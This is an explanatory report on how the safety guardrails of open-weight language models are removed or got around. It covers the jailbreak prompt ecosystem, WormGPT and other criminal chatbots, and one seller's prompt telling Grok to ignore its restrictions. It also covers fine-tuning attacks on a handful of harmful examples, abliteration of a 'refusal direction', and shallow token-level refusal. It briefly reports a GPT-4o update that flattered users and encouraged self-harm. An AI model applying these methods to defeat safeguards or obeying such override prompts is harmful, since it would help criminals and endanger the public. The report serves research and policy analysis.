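# Removing Safety Guardrails from Open-Weight AI Models: Jailbreaks, Uncensored Variants and Control After Release

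## What safety training does, and what changes when weights are published

Safety guardrails keep an AI model from helping with harmful requests, such as a request for a working computer virus or a recipe for nerve gas. Some are part of the software around the model, and others are refusals that the developer has trained into the model itself. When a developer publishes a model for download, the download doesn't include the protections in the surrounding software, and anyone with a copy can train or edit the refusals away. By 2023 criminals were advertising chatbots without restrictions, under names such as WormGPT. By late 2026 governments and AI companies were arguing over which models anyone should publish.

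An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model responds. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists about 117 billion of them for the larger of two models that the company released in August 2025. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, is available only through a service run by its developer or a licensed host. "Open-weight" is narrower than "open source", since most developers who publish weights do not publish the training data or training code.

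### How a model learns to refuse

Training has two main stages. In the first, pre-training, the developer has the model predict what comes next in an enormous body of text and adjusts its weights slightly after each error. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this involves billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has learned about chemistry, programming and many other subjects, and it will continue a dangerous text about as readily as a harmless one.

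The second stage, post-training, turns the base model into something people can use. Much of it is fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on a small, chosen set of examples. The developer shows the model good answers to imitate, then has it produce its own, rewarding the ones that human raters prefer and penalising the rest. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. For example, OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models at this stage to refuse requests for illicit advice, among other things.

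Safety training rewards and penalizes what the model writes. A model that has learned how a nerve agent works but declines to explain it scores as well as one that never learned it, so the training does little to remove the knowledge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pre-training, and that later attempts to remove or substantially alter it tend to fail. Developers also have reasons to leave much of it in place, because the same biology can help people build weapons or develop vaccines. The main alternative is data filtering, which removes hazardous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. OpenAI filtered some biosecurity material out of the gpt-oss data, and researchers are still studying how well such filters work.

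Safety training usually leaves hazardous information in a model and adds a learned tendency to withhold it. Experiments from 2023 onwards showed that this tendency can be removed with little effort.

### One request, two routes

Learned refusal is a model-level safeguard, which means it is held in the weights and comes with them when they are downloaded. System-level safeguards operate around the model and include input and output filters, monitoring, logs, identity checks and account bans. These are not part of the weights. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but Casper and colleagues call such tools trivial for anyone with a copy to disable. OpenAI made the same distinction when it released gpt-oss, warning businesses that they might have to add their own safeguards to match those built into its hosted products.

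In May 2026, someone asked Claude to prepare a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (Singh, 2026) reports that the request was blocked by a classifier, a system-level safeguard that screens for dangerous biology separately from the model. Anthropic's investigators then found a link to a military research institute, although the application described the researchers as civilians. They also found an intermediary platform that customers used to get around Claude's regional restrictions. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay networks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says the company uses what it learns from each case to strengthen its safeguards.

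Had the same person put the request to an open-weight model on a private computer, one of these protections would have remained.

| Protection | Closed service | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and access | The provider sees which account is asking and can restrict it | Missing: there is no account |
| Filter | A classifier can block the request or the answer | Missing, unless the user installs one and leaves it on |
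| Learned refusal | The model may decline | Present at first, but the user can remove it |
| Logging | Staff can review the exchange and look for related ones | Missing: the developer sees nothing |
| Account ban | The provider can cut off the user | Missing |
| Later patch | The provider can change the service for everyone | Missing: the copy stays as it is unless the user replaces it |

Running an open-weight model privately doesn't always require a large computer. The smaller gpt-oss model runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, and the larger one fits on a single high-end graphics processor.

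The left-hand column describes a service working well, but the chikungunya case also showed its limits. The intermediary platform sent prompts that Claude had rejected to other models with looser safeguards, and the operator returned under new identities after the ban. Even so, a ban hinders the user, and the provider learns from the attempt. Anthropic could study 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026 because the activity had passed through its servers. Developers cannot compile such a list for people who run their models on their own computers.

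### Three ways a safeguard fails

Some harmful requests succeed without a jailbreak because the safeguards never covered them. Developers use examples to train models to refuse, and refusals are less reliable where examples are scarce. Bengio and colleagues cite findings that chatbots are more likely to take harmful actions in languages that are rare in the training data. Filters have gaps too. In another case Singh describes, Anthropic's classifier let through a grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, because its stated aim was protective. Claude helped write the whole application, from hypothesis to statistical plan, in about an hour.

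A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse, without changing its weights. Both closed and open-weight models are vulnerable. One public initiative collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models, according to Bengio and colleagues, who describe a game of cat and mouse in which developers train against known attacks and attackers look for new ones. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports a recent example in which researchers at the security company Mindgard spent a week on Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and got it to produce material on bombs, chemical weapons and assassinations. Mindgard alerted Moonshot but received no reply. Moonshot could improve the next version in response to such a warning, but it could not repair the copies already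 in circulation.

With an open-weight model, a user can also change the weights. They can fine-tune the model until it stops refusing, or edit the weights directly to suppress refusals, a method called abliteration. Either method produces a stripped model, a copy that no longer refuses, which distributors often call "uncensored". A jailbreak may need repeating or adjusting for each new conversation, whereas a stripped model answers by default and its maker can share it with people who have no technical skill. Stripping alone does not teach a model anything new, so what it learned in pre-training still limits how much help it can give, although further fine-tuning can add harmful skills.

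Tamper resistance is the degree to which a safeguard survives deliberate changes to the weights. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so a defence can only make removing it more laborious. They also note that fine-tuning with no harmful purpose can weaken refusals. Some closed providers let customers fine-tune models through their own service, which creates a similar vulnerability, but the provider can inspect the training data and withdraw the fine-tuned model.

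Testers usually report a compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers. The rate means little without knowing whether they tested the model as released, with a jailbreak, or in a copy with its guardrails removed. A model can do well as released and fail completely in the other two conditions. Testers include the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

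### Why nobody can recall a published model

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, the main public library of open models. OpenAI could not have reversed that release in the same way. When it published the gpt-oss models, the company acknowledged that attackers could fine-tune them and that it would be unable to add protections or revoke access.

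A downloaded model is an ordinary file that works without any further contact with the developer. Hugging Face can delete a model's page, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier for casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can go on using it or upload it somewhere else. A developer can publish a corrected version but can't make people switch to it, and someone who wants the old version for its weaknesses has good reason to keep it. Products built on a flawed model also have its flaws until the companies that made them replace the model.

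The decision to publish therefore has to rest on a forecast. The usual measure is marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing models, tools and public information already allow. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger model for biological and cyber misuse, as an attacker might. It concluded that even this version stayed below the company's "High" capability threshold in both areas, and that on most of the biological tests at least one existing open model came close to matching it. Bengio and colleagues point out, however, that each release can look acceptable compared with the one before it while the total risk climbs, because every release raises the baseline for the next.

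### Who uses open weights, and why so many are Chinese

Most reasons for using open-weight models are unrelated to evading safeguards. Adapting a published model costs far less than training a leading one from scratch, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A hospital or law firm can run a model on its own machines to keep confidential records off outside servers. Developers adapt models to languages that large companies neglect, or to narrow jobs such as medical note-taking. Researchers can examine and alter the weights directly, and the release of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gave independent safety researchers this access to a near-frontier system.

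Sometimes the lack of a provider's filter is an advantage. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, investigators at Hugging Face first tried using leading closed models. According to CBS News, the safeguards on those models misclassified the investigators' reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face turned to open-weight models.

Chinese developers supply a large share of what these users download, accounting for 41% of all Hugging Face downloads in August 2026, according to *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026). *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which tracks about 1,500 of the main open language models, found that total downloads of Chinese models passed those of American models in the summer of 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, 942 million of them for Alibaba's Qwen family, and American models had 723 million.

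Download counts are a rough measure of use, because every automated test that fetches a model adds to the total, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers counts once. Published comparisons can also mix different kinds of count. Fortune (2026) set Alibaba's claim of more than 3 billion Qwen downloads beside much smaller figures for Google and Meta, but Alibaba's figure covers every platform and the others cover only Hugging Face. CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) gives like-for-like figures for 2026, in which Qwen still leads with about 2.05 billion downloads, compared with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta.

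Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* attributes this mainly to the Chinese models being the most capable open ones. Alibaba also publishes Qwen in many sizes, which matters because models with fewer than 10 billion weights make up about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*, which summarises a Stanford analysis, adds that licences have grown more generous and that US limits on chip exports pushed Chinese laboratories towards models that need less computing power.

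The share of new models built on Chinese ones may be a more telling figure for safeguards. Lambert and Brand put it at 70% of new adaptations on Hugging Face in February 2026. *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026) reports that 49.3% of the 1,845 models South Korean accounts published between January and August were built on Chinese ones, up from 1.2% in 2023. Each of these models starts with whatever refusals Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot trained into the original, and with any gaps they left.

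## 2023 to 2026: WormGPT and the underground market for unrestricted chatbots

WormGPT, the first widely known chatbot sold to criminals, ran on GPT-J, an open-weight model with about 6 billion weights. The research group EleutherAI published GPT-J in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. GPT-J is a base model, so it never went through safety training and had no refusals to remove.

The maker of the short-lived WormGPT reportedly started work on it in February 2023, announced it on a hacking forum in March and put it on sale in June (Simonovich, 2025, *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral*). Customers paid €60 to €100 a month or €550 a year, and a private installation cost about €5,000.

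Since the underlying model was free, the seller had to offer something more, so he advertised his training data. According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, he claimed to have fine-tuned GPT-J on confidential material that allegedly included malware code, phishing templates and descriptions of how to exploit software flaws. Krebs on Security (2023), a news site run by the reporter Brian Krebs, tracked down the seller, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer named Rafael Morais, who described the product more modestly. He said that WormGPT was no different from other uncensored models or a jailbroken ChatGPT, except that its dataset was big. He said it had roughly 200 paying customers.

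By then more than 100 news sites had covered WormGPT, according to Abnormal AI's *What Happened to WormGPT and What Are Cybercriminals Using Now?*, and Morais was trying to present it as "uncensored" rather than criminal. He told Krebs that his team had blocked subjects such as ransomware, financial crime and murder. Yet in late July the account selling WormGPT was still promising forum members malware that almost no antivirus program would detect. The project shut down on 8 August 2023, the day Krebs published the interview, and its makers blamed the press coverage.

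Payments to WormGPT continued for at least five weeks after its announced closure. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a study of criminal services built on language models, identified two cryptocurrency addresses that WormGPT used. They received 84 payments worth $28,325 in total, the first on 20 July 2023 and the last on 12 September. A WormGPT sales page was still online in June 2024. The researchers paid for access but never received it. Either the makers had not stopped selling, or someone else was collecting money under their name.

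### What buyers of the imitations received

Others quickly copied the idea. Lin and colleagues searched nine underground markets and forums and saw listings for criminal chatbots rise from two to 12 during July and August 2023. They identified 14 services in all, including FraudGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkBERT, and obtained working samples of nine.

The researchers then tried to identify the model each service used. Some sellers had supplied source code, which named the model. For services run on websites, the researchers inspected the hosting page or the traffic between the site and their own computer. Three cases remained uncertain, so they put the same requests to six candidate models, collected 15,114 answers and trained a classifier to recognise each model's way of writing. The classifier had a precision and recall of 0.87 in tests.

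Six of the seven services that could be matched to a model ran on closed models from OpenAI. The seventh used an uncensored version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. The remaining two samples were jailbreak prompts. Most of these sellers were therefore reselling access to someone else's unaltered model, in several cases with a jailbreak added.

Simonovich found the same practice two years later, when unrelated sellers were using "WormGPT" as a brand name for their own products. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) reported that Xanthorox, a service advertised as an independent model, also relied on jailbroken commercial models, which it accessed through their ordinary paid interfaces.

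### Which products a provider can cut off

Simonovich, who works for the security company Cato Networks, gained access to two products called WormGPT in 2025. One seller had advertised in October 2024 and the other in February 2025. Simonovich got each chatbot to output its system prompt, the instructions that an operator places before every conversation.

The chatbot from February 2025 passed its customers' requests to Grok, a closed model from Elon Musk's company xAI, along with instructions to ignore Grok's restrictions. The older chatbot's system prompt instructed it not to answer as the standard Mixtral model, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI. Under further questioning, the chatbot gave technical details that matched Mixtral's design. Models often misdescribe themselves, so these answers alone would be weak evidence, but the wording of the system prompt supports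 them. Simonovich thought the seller had probably fine-tuned Mixtral on criminal material. Both chatbots wrote a phishing email and a script for stealing Windows passwords when he asked.

The two versions would have looked much alike to a customer, but the companies behind the models were in very different positions. Every request to the Grok version passed through xAI's servers. In The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*, Simonovich said that xAI could in theory look for the seller's instructions in its traffic and revoke the seller's access. He expected a cat-and-mouse game. Within days of him extracting the Grok version's instructions, its operator had already rewritten them and added a rule against revealing them.

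Mistral had no comparable power over the other product, because the seller could run Mixtral on a private machine and charge customers for access. Neither xAI nor Mistral answered The Record's requests for comment.

Withdrawing a model can disable criminal services built on it, even when the provider does not intend to. On 4 January 2024 OpenAI retired two old models, Davinci-002 and Davinci-003, as part of a routine product change. Lin and colleagues found that three of their nine sampled services, WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT, stopped working as a result. The service running on the uncensored Llama 2 was still available in March. So were three that relied on jailbreaks, which shows that closed models did not guarantee a quick shutdown. A determined seller could also have switched to another OpenAI model.

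### How people share jailbreaks

Many people who wanted a chatbot to drop its restrictions copied a jailbreak someone else had posted instead of buying anything. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 1,405 of these prompts, shared by users between December 2022 and December 2023. Its title comes from an early and widely copied jailbreak for ChatGPT.

Most of the people sharing jailbreak prompts were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that posted one, 79% did so only once. Readers argued in the comments about whether a prompt worked. But 28 accounts kept revising and posting prompts for more than 100 days. The most active shared 36 prompts over 250 days and adapted its methods as companies released new models.

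People first shared jailbreak prompts on public discussion boards and in chat groups. From September 2023, the sharing moved largely to websites that collect prompts of every kind, and these sites supplied more than three quarters of the new jailbreaks in the following months. Some of them let users package a prompt with a model so that visitors could start chatting without copying the prompt. Members of some private groups asked one another not to repost their prompts in public, where an AI company might notice them. One set of related prompts took 109 days to spread from a private group to the websites and 142 days to reach the public boards.

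To see how long jailbreaks circulated, Shen and colleagues grouped them by similar wording into 131 families. About nine in ten families had fewer than nine prompts and lasted 42 days on average. The 11 larger families lasted 208 days on average, and about 24 accounts posted prompts in each. These durations measure how long people kept posting new versions. An individual prompt could stop working much sooner, but its family could survive because people kept repairing the prompts.

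The researchers also measured how OpenAI's updates affected the prompts. They asked three versions of GPT-3.5, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT, questions on 13 prohibited subjects.

| GPT-3.5 version | Compliance rate without a jailbreak | Average with a jailbreak from a large family | Most effective jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41% | 69% | nearly 100% |
| June 2023 | 41% | 67% | nearly 100% |
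| November 2023 | 42% | 10% | 48% |

The figures in the first column are high because the prohibited subjects included legal opinions and political lobbying, which the model discussed freely. The March version answered 5% of questions about illegal activity when they were asked plainly and 52% when they came with a jailbreak.

The November update hardly changed how the model treated plain questions, but it made the model refuse even simple arithmetic when the question came with a known jailbreak. Shen and colleagues inferred that OpenAI had added a safeguard that recognised the jailbreaks themselves. Small changes of wording restored much of the jailbreaks' effect, and a few less popular prompts still worked more than 80% of the time. Still, the update reached everyone who used that version through OpenAI, and people who had relied on the old prompts had to find or write new ones.

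Jailbreaks written for ChatGPT also worked on other companies' models. On Vicuna, a small open-weight model, they raised the average compliance rate from 48% to 66%, and the best prompt reached 95%. Those prompts still work on copies of Vicuna saved in 2023.

Later forum discussions suggest that the companies' repeated fixes made jailbreaking harder. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied posts on cybercrime forums and found that early success with jailbreaks had given way to frustration after late 2024. Users complained that working methods were hard to find and usually lasted a few days to a week. Some turned to open models that they could run offline, where a known jailbreak would keep working because the model was "frozen in time". These models needed a capable computer and gave slower, generally much worse answers.

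### Scams and poor products

Most public descriptions of criminal chatbots come from their sellers or from companies that sell protection against them, and both have reason to make the products sound powerful. Lin and colleagues bought and tested the chatbots they could get, which provides a partial check on those descriptions.

Some sellers delivered nothing. Researchers paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT but never received access, although the websites promised to email it automatically once payment cleared. Forum users reported scams involving FraudGPT, DarkBERT and DarkBARD, and some said the same of WormGPT. In *Hype vs. Reality*, an analysis for the security company Trend Micro, Sancho and Ciancaglini suspected that some of WormGPT's rivals might be little more than a jailbroken ChatGPT, repackaged to cheat customers who had heard of WormGPT. Four other services received consistently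 favourable reviews.

Lin and colleagues asked each working service for malicious programs and measured the share of responses containing code that would compile, meaning that a computer could turn it into something runnable. The share ranged from 5% to 67% across services. Price was a poor guide to performance. Evil-GPT, which cost $10, did better than BadGPT, which cost $120 a month.

All of the services failed at harder tasks. The researchers requested programs to exploit two known flaws in call-centre software and received 50. Only 22 compiled, and none of those broke into a working copy of the software. Seven programs from a slightly larger set succeeded on a training system full of deliberate weaknesses, so the services could produce textbook attacks but couldn't adapt them to a real target.

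The chatbots' phishing emails were less convincing than those written by people. In a test, 83 participants recognised 78% of the chatbots' phishing emails, compared with 69% of phishing emails from before GPT-3.5. The researchers had removed the sender addresses, which often reveal a fraud, and participants also flagged 39% of genuine emails, so the comparison between the two kinds of phishing is more useful than either figure alone.

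The products could produce malicious code. Two security professionals examined 30 programs that had compiled and escaped detection by VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products, and judged 26 malicious. The malicious programs included code for deleting files and stealing browser cookies. These tests date from 2023, and a seller who passes requests to a better model today would presumably deliver better answers.

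Unit 42 tested newer products in 2025 and drew a much more alarming conclusion. One, sold under the name WormGPT 4, came out around the end of September. When asked for a program to lock all the PDF files on a Windows computer, it wrote a working script and then a ransom note. A free tool, KawaiiGPT, produced a phishing email and code for moving between machines on a network. Unit 42 wrote of the "democratization of cybercrime" and argued that such tools let novices launch operations that previously required a knowledgeable hacker.

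Unit 42 itself calls several of the scripts rudimentary and says the network code offers nothing very new. It tested whether the tools would write the material, which is a much lower bar than showing that a novice could carry out an attack with it. WormGPT 4's developers will not say whether they trained a model or are jailbreaking someone else's. Their messaging channel had 571 subscribers, some of whom may not be customers, and KawaiiGPT claimed a little over 500 registered users.

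Prices had fallen as well. A year of the original WormGPT cost €550 in 2023, while WormGPT 4 cost $175 a year, or $220 for permanent access with the source code. Sellers now had to compete with free tools and models with their guardrails removed that could be downloaded from public platforms. Low prices make these products easier to buy, but they also suggest that sellers offer little that customers can't get elsewhere.

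### Who uses these products in 2025 and 2026

In late 2025 Google wrote that the underground trade in illicit AI tools "has matured in 2025", with several products that combined help with phishing, malware and finding software flaws. It believed this had lowered the barrier for criminals with few skills or resources. Google acknowledged that it could not directly prevent criminals from developing their own AI tools, but said that it monitors the market and uses what it learns to disrupt their operations.

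Hughes and colleagues looked at the market from the buyers' side and reached a different view. They used a University of Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They found nearly 98,000 discussion threads from November 2022 to December 2025 that touched on AI, and read over 3,200 of them closely. They later extended the data to 10 July 2026.

People often discussed criminal chatbots, but mostly to ask for free access, speculate about the future of hacking or show that a chatbot would discuss forbidden subjects. The researchers found no significant evidence of beginners using one to learn hacking or build a working tool. Interest had declined since early 2024, and there were never more than 25 threads about WormGPT at any one time. Some sellers, who presented themselves as the developers of a much-publicised chatbot running on GPT-J, wrote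 that it was merely an unrestricted ChatGPT and that a jailbreak would give anyone the same results or better.

Part of the explanation is that low-level cybercrime takes less programming than outsiders imagine. Beginners can already buy or copy finished scripts, and according to Hughes and colleagues they value the company and status of a hacking community as much as its knowledge. Experienced programmers find AI useful for ordinary coding, which rarely triggers a refusal and so needs no special chatbot. Many forum members adopted Claude for this work in the first half of 2026, and scammers responded by offering fake access to it.

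*All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) gives a similar picture of fraud. It divides the activity on a dark-web forum into six stages and finds most of the talk about AI in the stage concerned with building capability. The later stages of execution and extraction accounted for only 8 AI-related events out of more than 1,000. The study concludes that its evidence only partly supports the common belief that AI lowers the barriers to cybercrime. However, it counts what people discuss, and fraudsters have little reason to mention that they used AI to write a successful message.

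The study by Hughes and colleagues has the same weakness, because it covered only forums that anyone may join. Closed groups and professional gangs may behave differently, and some communities have moved to messaging apps, where WormGPT 4 found its audience. The researchers reply that a useful tool would normally have produced a visible trade in guides, add-ons and support, as earlier criminal tools did, and they found no such trade. Google's evidence comes from a wider range of attackers, including state-backed groups. By May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group described an "industrial-scale" use of AI in attacks, but that description covers mainstream models as well as criminal products.

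Both accounts can be true if the number of products has grown faster than their usefulness. Hughes and colleagues have the stronger evidence about amateurs on open forums, because it covers what people do with the tools as well as what sellers offer. Their evidence is much less informative about skilled attackers.

Hughes and colleagues also concluded that safeguards on mainstream chatbots had helped, even though people could get around them. Each fix slowed users down, and few methods lasted long enough for anyone to build a large operation on them. Sellers could charge for sexualised fake images of real women because the mainstream services of the time made such images difficult to produce. Forum users who turned to offline models avoided these fixes, but up to mid-2026 they usually had to settle for a worse model.

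## 2023 to 2025: Experiments show that refusals are easy to remove

Forum users who gave up on jailbreaks could turn to open-weight models without safety training, because that training can be removed cheaply. Several research teams demonstrated this in 2023. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which reviews the early work, lists one team that undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, for under $200 of computing. Over the next two years, researchers worked out much of why safety training is so easy to remove.

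### How little fine-tuning it takes

In 2023 Meta and OpenAI were encouraging customers to fine-tune their models. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested whether models would still refuse requests as before after fine-tuning. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model.

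The researchers collected 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that the two companies prohibited. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of replies rated 5, before and after fine-tuning on a few harmful requests paired with compliant answers.

| Model | As released | After 10 examples | After 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 91.8% |
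| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.0% |

Training on ten examples cost less than $0.20 on OpenAI's service. The developers had used thousands or millions of examples for safety training. None of the test instructions appeared in the new training data, so the models had lost a general tendency to refuse. Qi and colleagues concluded that safety training had made only "relatively surface-level changes".

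Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened refusals, though less. After training on a popular set of ordinary instructions, the rate of harmful responses rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. A company could therefore damage a model's safeguards by accident while adapting it for customer service. But safeguards can survive further training. In *Safety Training Persists Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers trained models first for safety and then for helpfulness in carrying out tasks, and 94% of the safety gain remained.

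The 2023 experiments suggested two defences for providers of closed models. OpenAI's checks on training data flagged none of the 100 harmful examples, but GPT-4 recognised all of them when the researchers used it as a judge, so a stricter filter was possible. Mixing 100 safe examples into the harmful ones cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%. Filtering was limited because a set of examples with nothing openly harmful in them passed every check and did almost as much damage. Meta could not use either defence on a downloaded copy of Llama.

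### One direction in the model's internal activity

The fine-tuning experiments did not explain how refusal works inside a model. A model's weights stay fixed while it runs, but it answers each request by computing new lists of numbers, called activations. Researchers can treat such a list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. They have found that some concepts, such as sentiment or the language of a text, correspond to directions in this space. The further the activations lie along one of these directions, the more strongly the concept is present.

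In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared the internal activity of 13 open-weight chat models on harmful and harmless requests. The models came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families and had between 1.8 billion and 72 billion weights. In each model, they found a single direction in this activity that controls refusal.

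When the researchers suppressed the direction, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions began to comply. Strengthening it made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful". Together, these results are good evidence that the direction helps cause refusal and does not merely accompany it.

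The team then made the suppression permanent by abliterating the models. This required no examples of harmful answers and cost less than $5 in computing for a model with 70 billion weights. Edited Qwen models complied with 78% to 84% of a standard set of 159 harmful requests. Edited Llama 2 models complied with 61% to 80%, but only 4% to 23% when they ran with Meta's default safety instructions. Anyone who runs a downloaded copy can leave those instructions out.

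This result meant that developers releasing a model could not prevent abliteration by keeping harmful training examples out of circulation, because the method doesn't use them. Arditi and colleagues nevertheless thought their method did little to change the overall risk of open weights, since fine-tuning could already remove refusals. They also left open what the direction represents, which might be "harm" or "danger" and lead to refusal only indirectly.

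Later work suggests that a single direction does not fully explain refusal. *Minionese* (2026) summarises two studies from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found that families of directions can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it, so a jailbroken model may still represent a request as harmful while answering it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal and reports that they correspond to distinct directions, but that adjusting any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

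If newer models spread refusal more widely, abliteration might be getting harder. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, tested this on five pairs of older and newer models. Each model got the same limited search for an effective edit, and Young then counted how many of 972 harmful requests it still refused. The results varied by model and method. With methods based on refusal directions, the newer OLMo model kept 37 percentage points more refusal than its predecessor, while the newer Mistral Small kept about one point less. With another kind of edit, the newer Gemma kept 26 points less. Most of these figures come from a single run, and repeated runs on smaller models varied considerably, so only the largest differences are informative.

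### Refusal in the first few words

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each choice depends on what it has already written. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) examines how far into a reply safety training has an effect. It compares the safety-trained versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with the base models Meta and Google made them from.

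Refusals were highly uniform. On harmful requests, the safety-trained Llama began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and the safety-trained Gemma began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. The researchers then started the base models' replies with one of several short refusals. Base models have learned from ordinary text how refusals usually continue, so this opening was enough to make most of their replies harmless. The share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to between 2% and 16% for Llama, and from 85.4% to between 1% and 14% for Gemma, depending on the wording of the refusal.

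Safety training can therefore succeed by changing little more than the opening of a reply. To check whether this had happened, Qi and colleagues compared the base and safety-trained models' predictions for each token in a set of harmful replies. The predictions differed greatly for the first few tokens and much less after that.

A simplified calculation shows why ordinary tests can miss this. The chance of a harmful reply is the chance that the model starts one multiplied by the chance that it then continues. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model starts a harmful reply 60% of the time and continues 90% of the time, so 54% of its replies are harmful. If training cuts the chance of starting to 1% but doesn't change the chance of continuing, only 0.9% of replies are harmful. The model looks safe, but it is just as likely as before to continue a harmful reply once it has started one.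 In the experiments, when a reply had begun harmfully, the safety-trained models went on to produce harmful content more than half the time.

The training methods help explain the shortcut. People who write example answers don't normally start giving bomb-making instructions and then change their minds, so the training data contains no examples of recovering from a bad start. Later training rewards or penalizes the model's own replies, but by then it already opens its replies to harmful requests with a refusal, so it rarely produces the harmful openings that would be penalized.

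Shallow refusal also explains why fine-tuning removed refusals so quickly in the 2023 experiments. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama on 100 harmful examples, the share of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six updates to the weights. Fine-tuning changed the first few tokens of the replies most. Safety training had altered little of what followed, so fine-tuning only had to undo its effect on those first tokens.

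In one of two remedies they tried, Qi and colleagues trained Llama on artificial replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. After a harmful opening, the share of harmful replies fell from 42–57% to below 5%, and the model's general usefulness barely changed. Deliberate fine-tuning on harmful data could still break this version's safeguards, though in several cases less completely. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a different training method that also made models suppress unsafe text much further into their replies.

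The other remedy was a form of fine-tuning that penalises changes to the first few tokens of the model's responses. Training on harmful examples this way raised Llama's rate of harmful responses to only 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under ordinary fine-tuning. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service could require customers to use this version. Someone who has downloaded the weights can still use ordinary fine-tuning, so later defences for open-weight models tried to build resistance into the weights themselves.

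### Measuring the safety gap

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation FAR.AI, proposed a way to measure what tests of a released model miss. It defined a model's effective dangerous capability as its capacity to give accurate, usable instructions in response to harmful requests. The safety gap is the difference in that capability between the original model and a copy with its safeguards removed.

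Measuring this directly would require realistic dangerous questions with answers written by experts. The researchers knew of no such test and thought that publishing one could itself be dangerous. They estimated the capability from two separate measurements:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

Accuracy is measured on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions test background knowledge relevant to weapons and attacks but don't include requests for help with either. The compliance rate is measured on 1,111 openly harmful requests in the same three fields.

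The numbers below are invented to show how the measure behaves. As released, both models refuse 95% of harmful requests. Removing the guardrails raises compliance to 90% in each, without changing the information stored in either model.

| Invented model | Accuracy | Capability as released | Capability when stripped | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50% | 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.025 | 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.45 | 0.425 |
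| Large | 80% | 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04 | 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72 | 0.68 |

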